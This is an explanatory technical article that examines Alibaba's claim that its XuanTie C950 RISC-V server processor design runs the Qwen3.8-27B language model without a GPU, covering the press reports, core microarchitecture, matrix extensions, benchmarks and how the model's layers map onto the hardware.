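# Alibaba's XuanTie C950 and the claim that a RISC-V processor runs Qwen3.8-27B without a GPU

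## What Alibaba announced in August 2026

The XuanTie C950 is a server processor design that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, announced in March 2026. Alibaba offers it for licence to other firms to build into their own chips. It uses RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions that anyone may implement without a licence fee. In August 2026 Alibaba's XuanTie team reported that the C950 runs Qwen3.8-27B, a language model from the same company, at 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second without a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually does such work. In October 2026 Alibaba said that it expects servers built on the C950 in 2027, so the August figures are for a design rather than a product on sale.

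### How the claim reached the press

On the morning of 18 August, the Chinese technology site ITBear科技资讯 published *玄铁RISC-V处理器助力Qwen3.8-27B 高效适配 推动大模型多场景落地应用*, an unsigned item that credits only "the internet" as its source. It reported that the XuanTie team had adapted Qwen3.8-27B to RISC-V, and that the C950, in a 64-core configuration, reached 30 tokens per second and delivered the first token of an answer within 1.9 seconds. It also reported a speed of 7.2 tokens per second on the same hardware for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a much larger related model with 2.4 trillion parameters. ITBear's next report omitted the larger model's speed.

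A day later, news reports were presenting the adaptation as a first. *颠覆认知！摆脱独立显卡束缚，阿里5nm RISC-V芯片成功原生跑通270亿大模型* (ITBear科技资讯, 2026), which credits the site CHINAZ, said that a RISC-V chip had run a 27-billion-parameter model directly for the first time, with no GPU and no emulation layer. On 20 August, *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU* (钟, 2026) attributed the announcement to Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, and dated it to 19 August. It added that there was "no binary translation" and described the speeds as measured. On 24 August, *Alibaba's RISC-V Chip Runs 27B AI Model Without a GPU* (Carter, 2026) made much the same claim in English, saying that the C950 had "just demonstrated" something no RISC-V chip had done before.

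All of these reports give the same two speeds, but this is weak corroboration. The figures almost certainly come from one Alibaba statement, and none of the reporters describes doing their own test.

The processor was nearly five months old by then. DAMO Academy had presented it on 24 March at its XuanTie conference in Shanghai, as 李 (2026) reported in *阿里达摩院发布RISC-V CPU玄铁C950 原生支持千亿参数大模型*. Alibaba published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, on 14 August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026). News of C950 support followed four days later. The August developments were therefore in software, with a new model made to work on a processor design that Alibaba had already shown.

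ITBear's first item calls this "Day 0" support, the industry's term for software that is ready when a model comes out. Such announcements are routine for major Chinese models. When Alibaba released the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version on 13 August, 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配* reported same-day support on AI chips from nine makers, including Nvidia and Huawei. Unlike those chips, the C950 is a general-purpose processor.

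### The parts of Alibaba involved

Three groups inside Alibaba are involved, and press reports often confuse them. DAMO Academy develops the XuanTie processors. By March 2026 it had released more than ten, and 李 counted almost a thousand end products that used them, from robots and cars to storage controllers. The Qwen team makes the language models. T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, "aims to compete with Nvidia Corp. and Huawei Technologies Co." in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alibaba Unveils New Chip Design to Meet Surging Demand for AI* (2026). It does so with Zhenwu, a line of AI accelerators separate from XuanTie. *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (Downing, 2026) covered the newest of these in September.

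The confusion goes back to when XuanTie processors carried the T-Head name, as in Aufranc's *T-Head XuanTie C908 RISC-V core targets AIoT applications* (2022). In March 2026, The Standard's *Alibaba unveils next gen chip for agentic AI company* still described both lines as T-Head's work. DAMO Academy is the better attribution today because it announced the C950 and, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils automotive RISC-V processor IP and roadmap for self-driving and robotics* (2026), presented a XuanTie design for cars in October.

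Zhenwu chips are Alibaba's substitute for Nvidia's GPUs, so it would be unsurprising for one to run a Qwen model. The August claim is about the C950, which belongs to the separate XuanTie family. Alibaba supplied the processor design, the model and the speed figures. According to ITBear科技资讯, the XuanTie and Qwen teams had already adapted earlier Qwen models under a joint programme from early 2026 with the slogan "Powered by XuanTie, Qwen Inside".

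### Instruction sets, and what "natively" means

Every processor carries out a fixed set of basic commands, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. This is its instruction set, and a program prepared for one instruction set does not run directly on another. The two dominant sets are x86, which Intel and AMD lead, and Arm, which powers most mobile processors (TrendForce, 2026). Intel and AMD keep x86 largely to themselves, while Arm charges other firms for licences. RISC-V is free to implement, though a finished RISC-V design such as the C950 can still cost money because of the engineering involved.

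A RISC-V machine can run programs meant for x86 or Arm through emulation or binary translation. Emulation uses software to imitate another kind of processor, command by command, while binary translation converts a finished program from one instruction set into another. Both usually make programs run more slowly. According to the August reports, the software ran "natively" (原生), without either method, meaning that the engineers had prepared it for RISC-V itself.

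Running Qwen3.8-27B on a RISC-V processor without a GPU is a smaller achievement than the wording suggests. A language model is a file of numbers that isn't tied to any instruction set. Only the program that does arithmetic with those numbers has to match the processor. Programmers can write such a program for any processor with enough memory, but the hard part is making it fast.

### CPU and GPU

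Running the model without a GPU is the more substantial part of the claim. A central processing unit, or CPU, typically has between a handful and a few hundred cores, each good at running long sequences of varied instructions. A GPU has its own fast memory and thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. This suits language models, which mostly multiply large blocks of numbers.

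ITBear科技资讯 and 钟 both report that the C950 has a matrix engine, which multiplies blocks of numbers, and a vector engine, which applies one operation to a whole row of them. CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026) describes the matrix engine as a co-processor that a chip designer can connect to the C950. Running the model without a GPU therefore means running it without a separate graphics card, but still with special hardware for AI arithmetic. The reported speeds depend on that hardware.

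### Parameters and quantization

The "27B" in Qwen3.8-27B stands for about 27 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute tokens. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, which means it uses all of its parameters for every token. Its 2.4-trillion-parameter relative is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 95 billion of its parameters for each token.

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, 27 billion parameters fill 54 gigabytes. That is more than any home graphics card holds, which is why people who run such models on their own machines rely on quantization. It stores each parameter in fewer bits, 8 or 4 instead of 16, and accepts some loss of accuracy in return. basecompute's *Qwen3.8-27B*, a version of this very model for Apple computers, takes up 28 gigabytes at 8 bits and 17 gigabytes at 4. (Plain multiplication gives 27 and 13.5. Quantized files also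 contain scaling factors, and they often keep some parts of the model at higher precision.)

ITBear科技资讯, 钟 and Carter all write that a model of this size normally needs a GPU with 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory. Given the sizes above, that is true only for a version at about 4 bits or fewer. None of them gives the precision at which the C950 reached its 30 tokens per second, although a 16-bit version involves roughly three times as much data as a 4-bit one.

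### Prefill and decoding

A short example shows what the two reported speeds refer to. Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Software first splits the question into seven tokens, one for each of the six words and one for the question mark.

The first stage is prefill. The processor already has the whole question, so it can run all seven tokens through the model together. This produces the first token of the answer, "The". The user's wait until then is the time to first token, which Alibaba reported as at most 1.9 seconds.

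The next stage is decoding. The processor feeds "The" back into the model and runs it again to get "capital", then again to get "of", and so on until the full stop. The answer also has seven tokens, so decoding takes six more runs. These runs cannot overlap, because each token depends on the one before it. The figure of 30 tokens per second describes this stage and means one run every 33 milliseconds.

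At face value, these figures mean a 300-token answer would take about 12 seconds, with 1.9 for the first token and almost 10 for the rest. Thirty tokens per second is a little over 20 English words per second, which is faster than people read. The 1.9 seconds are harder to interpret, because prefill takes longer as the prompt grows and neither ITBear科技资讯 nor 钟 gives the length of the prompt.

### Memory bandwidth

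The two stages also have different hardware limits. During prefill, the processor can read a block of parameters from memory once and use it for every token of the prompt, so with a long prompt, calculation speed is usually the limit. During decoding, it must read nearly all of a dense model's parameters for each new token and does little arithmetic with each one, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory per second.

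A processor that reads 100 gigabytes per second can go through a 17-gigabyte model about six times per second. With ordinary decoding, it can therefore produce at most about six tokens per second in a single conversation, however fast its arithmetic. Any claim about decoding speed is thus also a claim about memory, but the August reports include no information about the memory attached to the C950 beyond a comparison with an older XuanTie processor.

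### Was it a first?

钟 calls the C950 the first RISC-V processor in the world to run a model of this size without a GPU, emulation or binary translation. But ITBear's item of 18 August does not make this claim, and it lists two other chips containing XuanTie processors, Jiangyuan's D20 and Rockchip's RK1828, as already running Qwen3.8-27B. It does not explain whether the XuanTie cores in those chips do the arithmetic or only direct another engine that does it.

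The August announcement is also hard to reconcile with what DAMO Academy said in March. At the C950's launch, 李 reported, it said the chip natively supported Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 models with more than a hundred billion parameters. If that meant running them at a useful speed, running a 27-billion-parameter model in August was hardly a new threshold. Otherwise, it is unclear what "support" meant in August as well.

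Cheaper RISC-V hardware had already been advertised as able to run models of similar size. TweakTown's *Sipeed's new K3 RISC-V SBCs can run 30B-parameter LLMs* described small boards, priced from $299 to $629, with an advertised speed of 10 tokens per second on 30-billion-parameter models. A dense model of that size would require the board to read at least 150 gigabytes per second even at 4 bits, which is a lot for such a device. The advertised model was therefore probably a mixture-of-experts model, which requires reading far less data per token. Alibaba could still claim a narrower record, for running a dense model of this size on a RISC-V server processor.

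### The questions behind the claim

Whether this was a first matters less than what the C950 is and what "runs" means. The August reports describe a 64-core chip, but Alibaba licenses a design that a customer must still turn into a chip. It also matters which part of the processor does which part of the model's computation, and how much memory the processor needs and at what speed.

It is unclear whether anyone measured the speeds on a finished chip. 钟 uses the word "measured" but does not name the machine, and engineers can also get such figures from a prototype or a simulation. In March, TrendForce reported only that Alibaba had "verified" the design on a 5-nanometre process and had not disclosed a manufacturer.

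The last uncertainty comes from translation. On 20 August, DonanımHaber's *Alibaba, Nvidia'yı izliyor* reported that the chip could run the model "yerel olarak". The phrase ordinarily means "locally", but Turkish technology writers also use it for "natively", which is what the Chinese reports had claimed. "Natively" concerns the instruction set, while "locally" means that the model runs on the user's own machine and not on a remote service such as the hosted version that Qwen announced alongside the weights. A 64-core server in a company's own machine room would count as local, though many readers will have pictured a computer on a desk.

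## The C950 as a processor design

Reports that call the C950 a 64-core chip leave out several steps between a design and a working computer. A core is the part of a processor that carries out a program's instructions. Designers place cores close together in clusters, where they can share some memory. A system-on-chip combines one or more clusters on a single piece of silicon with memory controllers, network connections and other components the cores need. A server is a complete machine with one or more of these chips, memory, storage and a power supply.

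The C950 is processor IP (short for "intellectual property"), a licensed design that covers the core and the cluster. The customer builds a system-on-chip around it. A cluster holds at most eight cores, according to CNX Software, so a 64-core chip needs eight clusters and an interconnect, the on-chip network that carries data between them. 钟 describes this arrangement, with AMBA CHI as the interconnect. CHI is an Arm standard that also keeps the cores' copies of data consistent, so that no core keeps using an old value after another has changed it.

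The figure of 64 cores therefore describes one particular chip, built or planned, not the C950 design itself. The core count was still unspecified at the launch in March, according to Briefly's *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized for Chinese AI*, a summary of a report in The Register. Another licensee could use the same design in a chip with eight cores.

The previous design, the C930, caused the same confusion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba launches RISC-V-based XuanTie C930 server CPU* said in its headline that a chip would arrive within the month. A reader posting as brucehoult objected that the C930 is a core, and that "shipping" a core means making its files available to licensees, who then need years to design a chip. According to brucehoult, Alibaba announced the earlier C910 in July 2019, and customers received machines with chips based on it in July 2023 and January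 2024.

### An instruction's path through the core

The C950 runs at up to 3.2 GHz. Its core has a 16-stage pipeline, eight-wide decoding and an out-of-order window of more than 1,000 instructions, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026).

A pipeline works like an assembly line. The core fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it (works out which operation to perform and on which numbers), carries it out and stores the result. It splits this work into 16 short stages, which allow a faster clock than longer stages would. An instruction takes at least 16 ticks, about 5 nanoseconds, to pass through, but new ones can enter at every tick.

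A longer pipeline wastes more work when the core mispredicts a branch, an instruction such as "if this number is zero, continue elsewhere". Programs are full of branches, and the core has to predict each outcome before computing it. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards everything it has fetched since. At eight instructions per tick, a wrong prediction discovered a dozen stages in wastes almost a hundred instruction slots. The C910 had a shorter pipeline of 12 stages and could issue only three instructions per tick. Even so, as *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores* (2025) describes, it needed several levels of branch prediction, including a table of about 4,000 earlier branch targets.

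Eight-wide decoding means the C950 can decode up to eight instructions per clock tick. Real programs rarely keep up that rate, because many instructions need the result of an earlier one. Out-of-order execution recovers some of the lost time. Suppose a program loads a number from memory, adds 1 to it, and then multiplies two other numbers. The addition has to wait for the load, but the multiplication doesn't, so the core does it first. The window is the number of instructions the core can hold at once while it looks for ones that are ready to run.

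A load from main memory takes around 100 nanoseconds, or 320 ticks at 3.2 GHz. At three instructions per tick, a good rate for an ordinary program, the core could execute 960 instructions in that time. A window of 1,000 instructions could therefore keep the core busy for roughly the whole load, if the program contains enough independent work. Recent Intel and AMD cores have windows of about 450 to 600 instructions. Alibaba's figure is so much higher that the company may be counting differently.

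Caches, which are small, fast memories close to the core, avoid many of these waits. The first-level cache delivers a number in four clock ticks, according to Briefly. Each core also has its own second-level cache of 256 kilobytes to 3 megabytes, and the cores can share an optional third-level cache of up to 8 megabytes. The licensee chooses the sizes, so two C950 chips could behave quite differently.

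A 64-core chip with every option at its maximum and one third-level cache per cluster would have 256 megabytes of cache. Qwen3.8-27B is more than fifty times as large even at 4 bits per parameter, so decoding speed still depends on main memory. A wide decoder and a large window don't change that. They mainly help programs with many branches and scattered data, such as databases and web servers. A language model's arithmetic is far more regular and depends on the vector unit and the matrix engine.

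### The RVA23 profile and the vector unit

RISC-V has a small base instruction set and many optional extensions. Designers can leave out the extensions a product doesn't need, but a program that relies on an extension fails on a processor that lacks it. According to 网易's *玄铁出货超60亿颗！达摩院补齐软硬生态，重塑RISC-V高端局！* (2026), DAMO Academy's chief scientist, Meng Jianyi (孟建熠), conceded in October that the industry was going through a phase of fragmentation.

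RVA23 is the industry's main answer to this problem. It is a profile, meaning a fixed list of extensions that a processor must include, and it lets programmers prepare one version of their software for all RVA23 processors. The list includes the vector extension and support for hypervisors, the programs that cloud companies use to divide one server among many customers. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has fully supported RVA23 since its April 2026 long-term release, according to 网易. Because the C950 follows the profile, its buyers should in principle be able to use standard Linux software without waiting for a special XuanTie edition.

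The C950's vector unit implements version 1.0 of the RISC-V Vector extension. It holds rows of numbers in vector registers, whose length the extension does not fix. A program checks how many numbers the processor can take at once and adjusts, so the same program runs on narrow and wide hardware. The speed still depends on the width, which CNX Software does not give for the C950. SpacemiT (2026), which makes the K3 chip used on Sipeed's cheap boards, advertises vectors of up to 1,024 bits, enough for 64 numbers of 16 bits each.

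### A matrix extension of XuanTie's own

RVA23 includes no matrix instructions. The C950 gets them from version 0.5 of the Attached Matrix Extension (AME). The name is misleading because RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, has a task group of the same name. RISC-V International (2025) assigned that group to specify matrix instructions for AI, and the group's framework was still changing in December 2025, when RISC-V International reported a "strategic pivot" towards more flexibility. CNX Software describes the C950's AME as proprietary to XuanTie, so "AME v0.5" is not a draft of the common standard, although XuanTie may hope to influence that standard.

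RISC-V International defines an "attached" matrix unit as one that takes its instructions from the same program as the core, in the same order, but keeps its data in its own matrix registers. It does not depend on the vector extension. *CUTEv2* (Ye, Wang et al., 2026) compares this with other approaches. IBM's matrix instructions and a rival RISC-V proposal called IME use the vector unit's registers, which saves hardware but limits how large a block the processor can multiply at once. Intel's AMX and the RISC-V AME approach use separate registers for rectangular blocks of numbers, called tiles, with their own connection to memory.

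XuanTie has revised its matrix instructions several times. RISC-V International's *XuanTie Matrix Multiply Extension Instructions* describes an earlier set that could scale from 0.5 to 32 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), depending on register size. The published version has since reached 0.6, which XUANTIE-RV's *RISC-V Matrix Extension Specification Proposal V0.6.0* calls a proposal "still under construction". Version 0.6 uses separate registers for inputs and results and makes their shape adjustable. If the C950's version 0.5 is an earlier stage of the same proposal, programs written for the C950 may need changes to run on later XuanTie hardware.

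This also qualifies the word "natively" in the August reports. The C950 needs no translation to run RISC-V programs, but programs that use its matrix engine contain instructions that other RVA23 processors don't support. 虎嗅网's *英伟达Vera CPU即将进入中国客户下单系统，中国RISC-V高性能计算迎战* (2026) attributes the fragmentation of RISC-V software to private instructions like these. It describes a competing 40-core server processor whose maker has added none, hoping to keep software compatible for longer. XuanTie could hardly have avoided private instructions and still offered a matrix engine in 2026, because no standard for one was finished when it launched the C950.

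### The same multiplication in scalar, vector and matrix instructions

A small example shows why a matrix engine is worth the trouble. Take two blocks of four numbers each:

A = (1 2 / 3 4) and B = (5 6 / 7 8), where the slash separates the rows.

Each number in the result combines a row of A with a column of B. The top left number is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the full result is (19 22 / 43 50).

An ordinary, or scalar, instruction handles one pair of numbers. The core starts each result at zero, then uses a multiply-add instruction to multiply a pair and add the product to the running total. Each of the four results needs two of these instructions, for a total of eight.

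A vector instruction can handle a row of B at once. The core multiplies the row (5 6) by 1 to get (5 6), then multiplies the row (7 8) by 2 and adds the result, which gives (19 22). Two more instructions produce the second row, for a total of four.

With matrix instructions, the core loads A into one tile register and B into another. A single instruction then multiplies the two tiles and writes all four results to a third register.

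The gap widens quickly as the blocks grow. The counts below leave out loading and storing, and assume a vector register holds one full row and a tile register holds one full block.

| Size of each block | Scalar multiply-adds | Vector multiply-adds | Matrix multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 16 | 1 |
| 16 × 16 | 4,096 | 256 | 1 |

One matrix instruction can take many ticks, so these counts don't measure speed. The savings come from the core fetching and decoding fewer instructions, and from the engine loading each number once and using it several times. In a 16 × 16 multiplication, every number in A and B takes part in 16 multiply-adds.

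The savings increase when the numbers have fewer bits. *X-HEEP Matrix Spec*, a research design from the Swiss university EPFL that closely follows an earlier XuanTie proposal, has tile registers that each hold 4 × 4 numbers of 32 bits, 4 × 8 of 16 bits or 4 × 16 of 8 bits. A single instruction then performs 64, 128 or 256 multiply-adds, respectively. The C950's tile sizes may well differ, but it too can do more multiply-adds per instruction with smaller formats.

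### Number formats and the figure of 8 TOPS

XuanTie calls its matrix engine the Tensor Processing Engine (TPE). Machine Herald's *Alibaba Unveils XuanTie C950, the Most Powerful RISC-V Processor Ever Built* (2026) gives a peak of 8 TOPS per engine. This is weak evidence because a language model wrote the article and it cites The Register for the figure.

The listed formats range from 16-bit floating point (FP16) down to 4-bit whole numbers (INT4), and include FP8, MXFP4 and RVFP4. Floating-point formats can represent a wider range of magnitudes than whole numbers of the same length. MXFP4 stores each number in 4 bits and adds one shared scaling factor for every 32 numbers, for an average of 4.25 bits per number. RVFP4 may be a related RISC-V format, judging by its name. With support for such formats, the engine can work directly on a quantized model, while hardware without this support would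 first have to expand the parameters to 8 or 16 bits.

The article gives no precision for the 8 TOPS figure, which makes it ambiguous. Peak speed is the clock rate times the number of multiply-adds per tick times two, because a multiply-add counts as two operations. Ye and colleagues designed a matrix unit with 16 arithmetic blocks, each of which takes 512 bits, or 64 8-bit numbers, from each input per tick. At 2 GHz, the unit reaches 2 billion × 16 × 64 × 2, or about 4 TOPS, at 8 bits. At 16 bits, it reaches about 2 TOPS. Chip makers most often quote TOPS at 8 bits, but a maker whose engine supports 4-bit formats has a reason to quote the higher 4-bit figure.

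The 8 TOPS figure also doesn't fit the C950's clock speed very well. At 3.2 GHz, it equals 1,250 multiply-adds per clock cycle, which is unusual because engineers usually build such hardware in powers of two. An engine that does 2,048 per cycle at 2 GHz would reach 8.2 TOPS. The TPE may therefore run more slowly than the cores around it, though this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

The number of engines is a bigger uncertainty, because Machine Herald gives only the speed of one. A 64-core chip might have 64 engines, one per core, or eight, one per cluster. If 8 TOPS is an 8-bit figure and every core has its own engine, the C950 compares well with established processors. Ye and colleagues give the 8-bit peak per core as 4.6 TOPS for Intel's Xeon 8580, 4 for the faster cores of Apple's M4 and 2 for IBM's Power10 S1022. If eight cores share an engine, each has the equivalent of 1 TOPS,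 half of IBM's figure.

Peak speed is a poor guide to actual speed. In simulation, Ye and colleagues' unit ran a small Llama 3 model 2.31 times as fast as the Xeon, although its peak speed was slightly lower and its memory bandwidth about the same. They attribute a third of the gain to running the vector and matrix units at the same time.

### Testing the performance record

Alibaba's headline figure in March was a score of more than 70 on SPECint2006, which the company presented as a record for RISC-V. SPECint2006 is a set of programs, including a compiler and a chess engine, that mostly work with whole numbers. It does not measure matrix performance. According to WikiChip, scores are relative to a 1997 Sun workstation with a 296 MHz processor, so a score of 70 means that one core runs the programs roughly 70 times as fast as that machine.

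CNX Software puts the C950 at over 22 points per GHz, which at 3.2 GHz does come to about 70. Points per GHz measure how much work a core does per clock cycle, and Chinese RISC-V firms treat 15 as the entry mark for high-performance computing. In June 2026, 虎嗅网 counted at least five commercial designs above that mark, some of them at 16 to 18, with clocks above 3.4 GHz. A core with 18 points per GHz would score about 61 at 3.4 GHz. SpacemiT advertises a little over 9 points per GHz for its K3, which is already on sale. The C950's claim to a RISC-V record therefore looks sound if the score of 70 is accurate.

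The C950 is a smaller advance over its predecessor, the C930, than over the older C920. Alibaba said the C950 was more than three times as fast as the C920, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba unveils flagship RISC-V chip XuanTie C950 to meet surging AI demand* (2026). Tom's Hardware mentioned a rumoured 15 points per GHz for the C930 in 2025, and in October 2026 网易 gave scores of 17 for the C930 and 22 for the C950. The 网易 scores imply an improvement of about 30 per cent per clock cycle, which is still large for a single generation.

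SPEC, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, retired the 2006 suite in January 2018 and requires anyone publishing a new result to state plainly that the suite is retired. Neither 李 nor CnTechPost mentions this when reporting the 70 points. SPEC marked the suite's successor, from 2017, as retired in November 2026, and the current version is SPEC CPU 2026. RISC-V firms may keep using the 2006 suite because it lets them compare new cores with old ones, but this makes it difficult to compare their cores with current Intel, AMD and Arm processors.

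Sharwood (2026), in *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized to run China's top AI models*, reported in The Register that photos of a slide at the launch suggested a SPECint2017 result of "2.6GHz". That is a clock rate, not a score, so the slide probably gave 2.6 points per GHz, or about 8.3 at full speed. Sharwood also cited an analysis by Laurie Kirk, a researcher at Google, which puts the C950 nearly level with Apple's M1, a laptop and desktop chip from 2020.

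Kirk's comparison agrees with independent measurements. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2017 Rate*, one person's collection of test results, includes the M1 and several recent server processors. The lower score in each row comes from standard compiler settings and the higher one from more aggressive optimization and a faster memory allocator.

| Processor, one core | Clock | SPECint2017 |
|---|---|---|
| C950 (Alibaba's figure, if per GHz) | 3.2 GHz | about 8.3 |
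| Apple M1, performance core | 3.2 GHz | 7.97 to 9.14 |
| Intel Xeon 6975P-C | 3.9 GHz | 7.38 to 8.03 |
| AWS Graviton 5 (Arm) | 3.3 GHz | 9.10 to 9.89 |
| AMD EPYC 9R45 | 4.5 GHz | 9.07 to 10.3 |

The Register's subheading called the C950 "years behind western fare", which is fair when it is compared with Apple's newer chips. But the M1 was exceptional for its time. Frumusanu (2020), in *The 2020 Mac Mini Unleashed*, found that it beat Intel's best desktop processor in most of the SPECint2006 programs. Server processors also give up some speed per core to fit in more cores. Among the servers in the table, the C950's figure is slightly above Intel's and 10 to 20 per cent below AMD's and Amazon's.

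These results are not directly comparable. jia.je tested working machines, while the C950's score comes from an Alibaba slide that doesn't list the compiler settings. Those settings alone change the M1's score by 15 per cent. Frumusanu traced a large jump in one SPECint2006 program to a single compiler option that Apple switches on by default. The C950 could plausibly rank anywhere from just below the Xeon to level with the Graviton.

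Outsiders can check more about the C910 than about the C950, because Alibaba published the C910's source code. Chips and Cheese's *Alibaba/T-HEAD's Xuantie C910* used that code to trace how the core fetches and decodes instructions, down to the bits it reads at each step. Machine Herald reported that Alibaba had not said at the C950's launch whether it would publish the C950's design too.

Even if confirmed, a SPECint2006 score of 70 would be weak evidence of how well the C950 runs Qwen3.8-27B, because the benchmark runs on one core, does not use the matrix engine and involves far less data than a 27-billion-parameter model. The score is better evidence of how well the chip handles other server work, such as running the databases and web tools that an AI agent uses.

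## How the model's work is divided on the processor

To produce one token, Qwen3.8-27B represents the previous token as a list of 5,120 numbers and passes the list through 64 layers, each of which changes the numbers a little. It then turns the list into a score for every token in a vocabulary of about 248,000. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. The multiplications come in different shapes, and the C950 has three kinds of hardware for them: the matrix engine, the vector unit and the ordinary part of the core.

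### The layers of Qwen3.8-27B

According to the Qwen team's model card, the model's 64 layers are 16 repeats of a group of four. The first three layers in each group use Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses gated attention. Both bring in information from earlier tokens. Each layer then has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The design comes from the older Qwen3.5 models. Its 2.4-trillion-parameter relative also has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026).

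The dimensions on the model card are enough to work out roughly where the parameters are. Most are in weight matrices, which are blocks of fixed numbers that the processor multiplies with a token's list of numbers. This multiplication is called a projection when it turns the list into another one, such as a query or a key.

| Part of the model | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 feed-forward networks | 17.1 billion | 64% |
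| Projections in 48 Gated DeltaNet layers | 5.6 billion | 21% |
| Projections in 16 attention layers | 1.7 billion | 6% |
| Tables for input and output tokens | 2.5 billion | 9% |

The calculated total of 26.9 billion parameters is consistent with the advertised 27 billion. It assumes that each feed-forward network has three matrices, which matches the SwiGLU function listed in ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B*, and that the attention gate is as large as the queries. Gated DeltaNet is the unusual part of the model, but almost two thirds of the parameters are in plain feed-forward networks.

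### Attention and its growing cache

In ordinary attention, each token produces a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The processor multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average of the values. For example, when the model is about to write "Canberra", the key of "Australia" should get a high score, so that its value makes up much of the average.

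Keys and values don't change once the processor has computed them, so it stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token. Each attention layer in Qwen3.8-27B has 24 sets of queries but only 4 sets of keys and values, so six sets of queries share each set of keys and values. Each key and each value has 256 numbers, so the cache stores 2,048 numbers per token in each attention layer, or 32,768 across all 16.

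At 16 bits per number, each token takes up 64 kilobytes in the cache. The model accepts up to 262,144 tokens without special settings, and a cache for that many would take up 17 gigabytes. If all 64 layers used attention, the cache would take up 69 gigabytes, more than the model's parameters at the same precision.

### Gated DeltaNet

A Gated DeltaNet layer has no such cache. It keeps a block of numbers of fixed size, the state, and changes it with each token. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, give this formula for the update:

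Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ αₜ(I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Sₜ₋₁ is the state before the current token, and Sₜ is the state after it. kₜ and vₜ are the current token's key and value. I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The model computes new values of αₜ and βₜ, both between 0 and 1, for each token. To read from the state, the layer multiplies it by the token's query.

For example, a very small state, (10 20), holds the value 10 under the key (1 0) and the value 20 under the key (0 1). A token then arrives with the key (1 0), the value 30, β = 0.5 and α = 0.9.

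1. The expression in brackets removes half of what the state holds under the token's key, because β is 0.5. The state becomes (5 20).
2. Multiplying by α shrinks everything by a tenth, to (4.5 18).
3. The last term adds half of the new value under the same key, which gives (19.5 18).

The first entry has moved about halfway from 10 to 30, and the second has faded slightly. β therefore controls how far a new value replaces the old one under the same key, and α controls how quickly the whole state fades. With α close to 0, the layer clears its state almost completely, which is useful when the text changes subject.

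Qwen3.8-27B has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers, each with 48 states of 128 × 128 numbers. Together, these states contain 37.7 million numbers, as many as the KV cache holds for 1,152 tokens. This total does not grow with the number of tokens processed.

The drawback is that a fixed state has limited capacity. Yang and colleagues explain that its dimension, here 128, limits how many key-value pairs it can keep fully distinct, and further pairs begin to interfere with one another. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether the models could retrieve a number hidden in long essay text. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers succeeded 92 per cent of the time with about 4,000 tokens of text, but only 30 per cent with 8,000.

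On six retrieval tasks with real documents, the same model averaged 30.6 points, compared with 37.0 for an ordinary attention model. Two hybrids of the two scored 39.0 and 40.1. Those hybrids applied attention only to the latest 2,000 tokens, while Qwen3.8-27B applies it to the whole text, so the scores don't apply directly to it. They do explain why Qwen's designers would keep attention in every fourth layer.

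Two kinds of memory also make the software harder to write. To return to an earlier point in a conversation, a program can drop the latest keys and values from the KV cache, but it needs a saved copy of the Gated DeltaNet state because it can't undo changes to that state. A server that handles several requests at once also needs a separate set of states for each one. In *Qwen3.8-27B-AWQ*, a 4-bit version of the model, mattbucci warns that these extra states reduce the memory left for long texts.

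### One token through four layers

According to ITBear科技资讯, the C950 divides the model's work among three parts of the processor. The matrix engine runs attention projections, feed-forward networks and other work that is mostly matrix multiplication. The vector unit runs operations such as RMSNorm and rotary position encoding. The ordinary core handles control and irregular calculations.

The table applies this to a token passing through one group of four layers. The steps in the first seven rows happen three times, once in each Gated DeltaNet layer. The attention layer then performs the steps in the last four rows, and it has its own RMSNorm and feed-forward network. "Reported" marks assignments based on ITBear's description, and "inferred" marks those based on the kind of arithmetic involved.

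| Operation | Size for one token | Hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm (before each of the two halves of a layer) | 5,120 numbers | Vector unit | Reported |
| DeltaNet input projections | 5,120 in, 16,480 out | Matrix engine | Reported |
| Short convolution and rescaling | 10,240 numbers | Vector unit | Inferred |
| Updating and reading the states | 48 blocks of 128 × 128 | Vector unit in decoding, matrix engine in prefill | Inferred |
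| DeltaNet output projection | 6,144 in, 5,120 out | Matrix engine | Reported |
| Feed-forward multiplications | 5,120 to 17,408 twice, then back | Matrix engine | Reported |
| Activation function in the feed-forward network | 17,408 numbers | Vector unit | Inferred |
| Attention input projections | 5,120 in, 14,336 out | Matrix engine | Reported |
| Rotary position encoding | 64 of every 256 numbers in queries and keys | Vector unit | Reported |
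| Scores, softmax and weighted average | All stored keys and values | Vector unit in decoding, both in prefill | Inferred |
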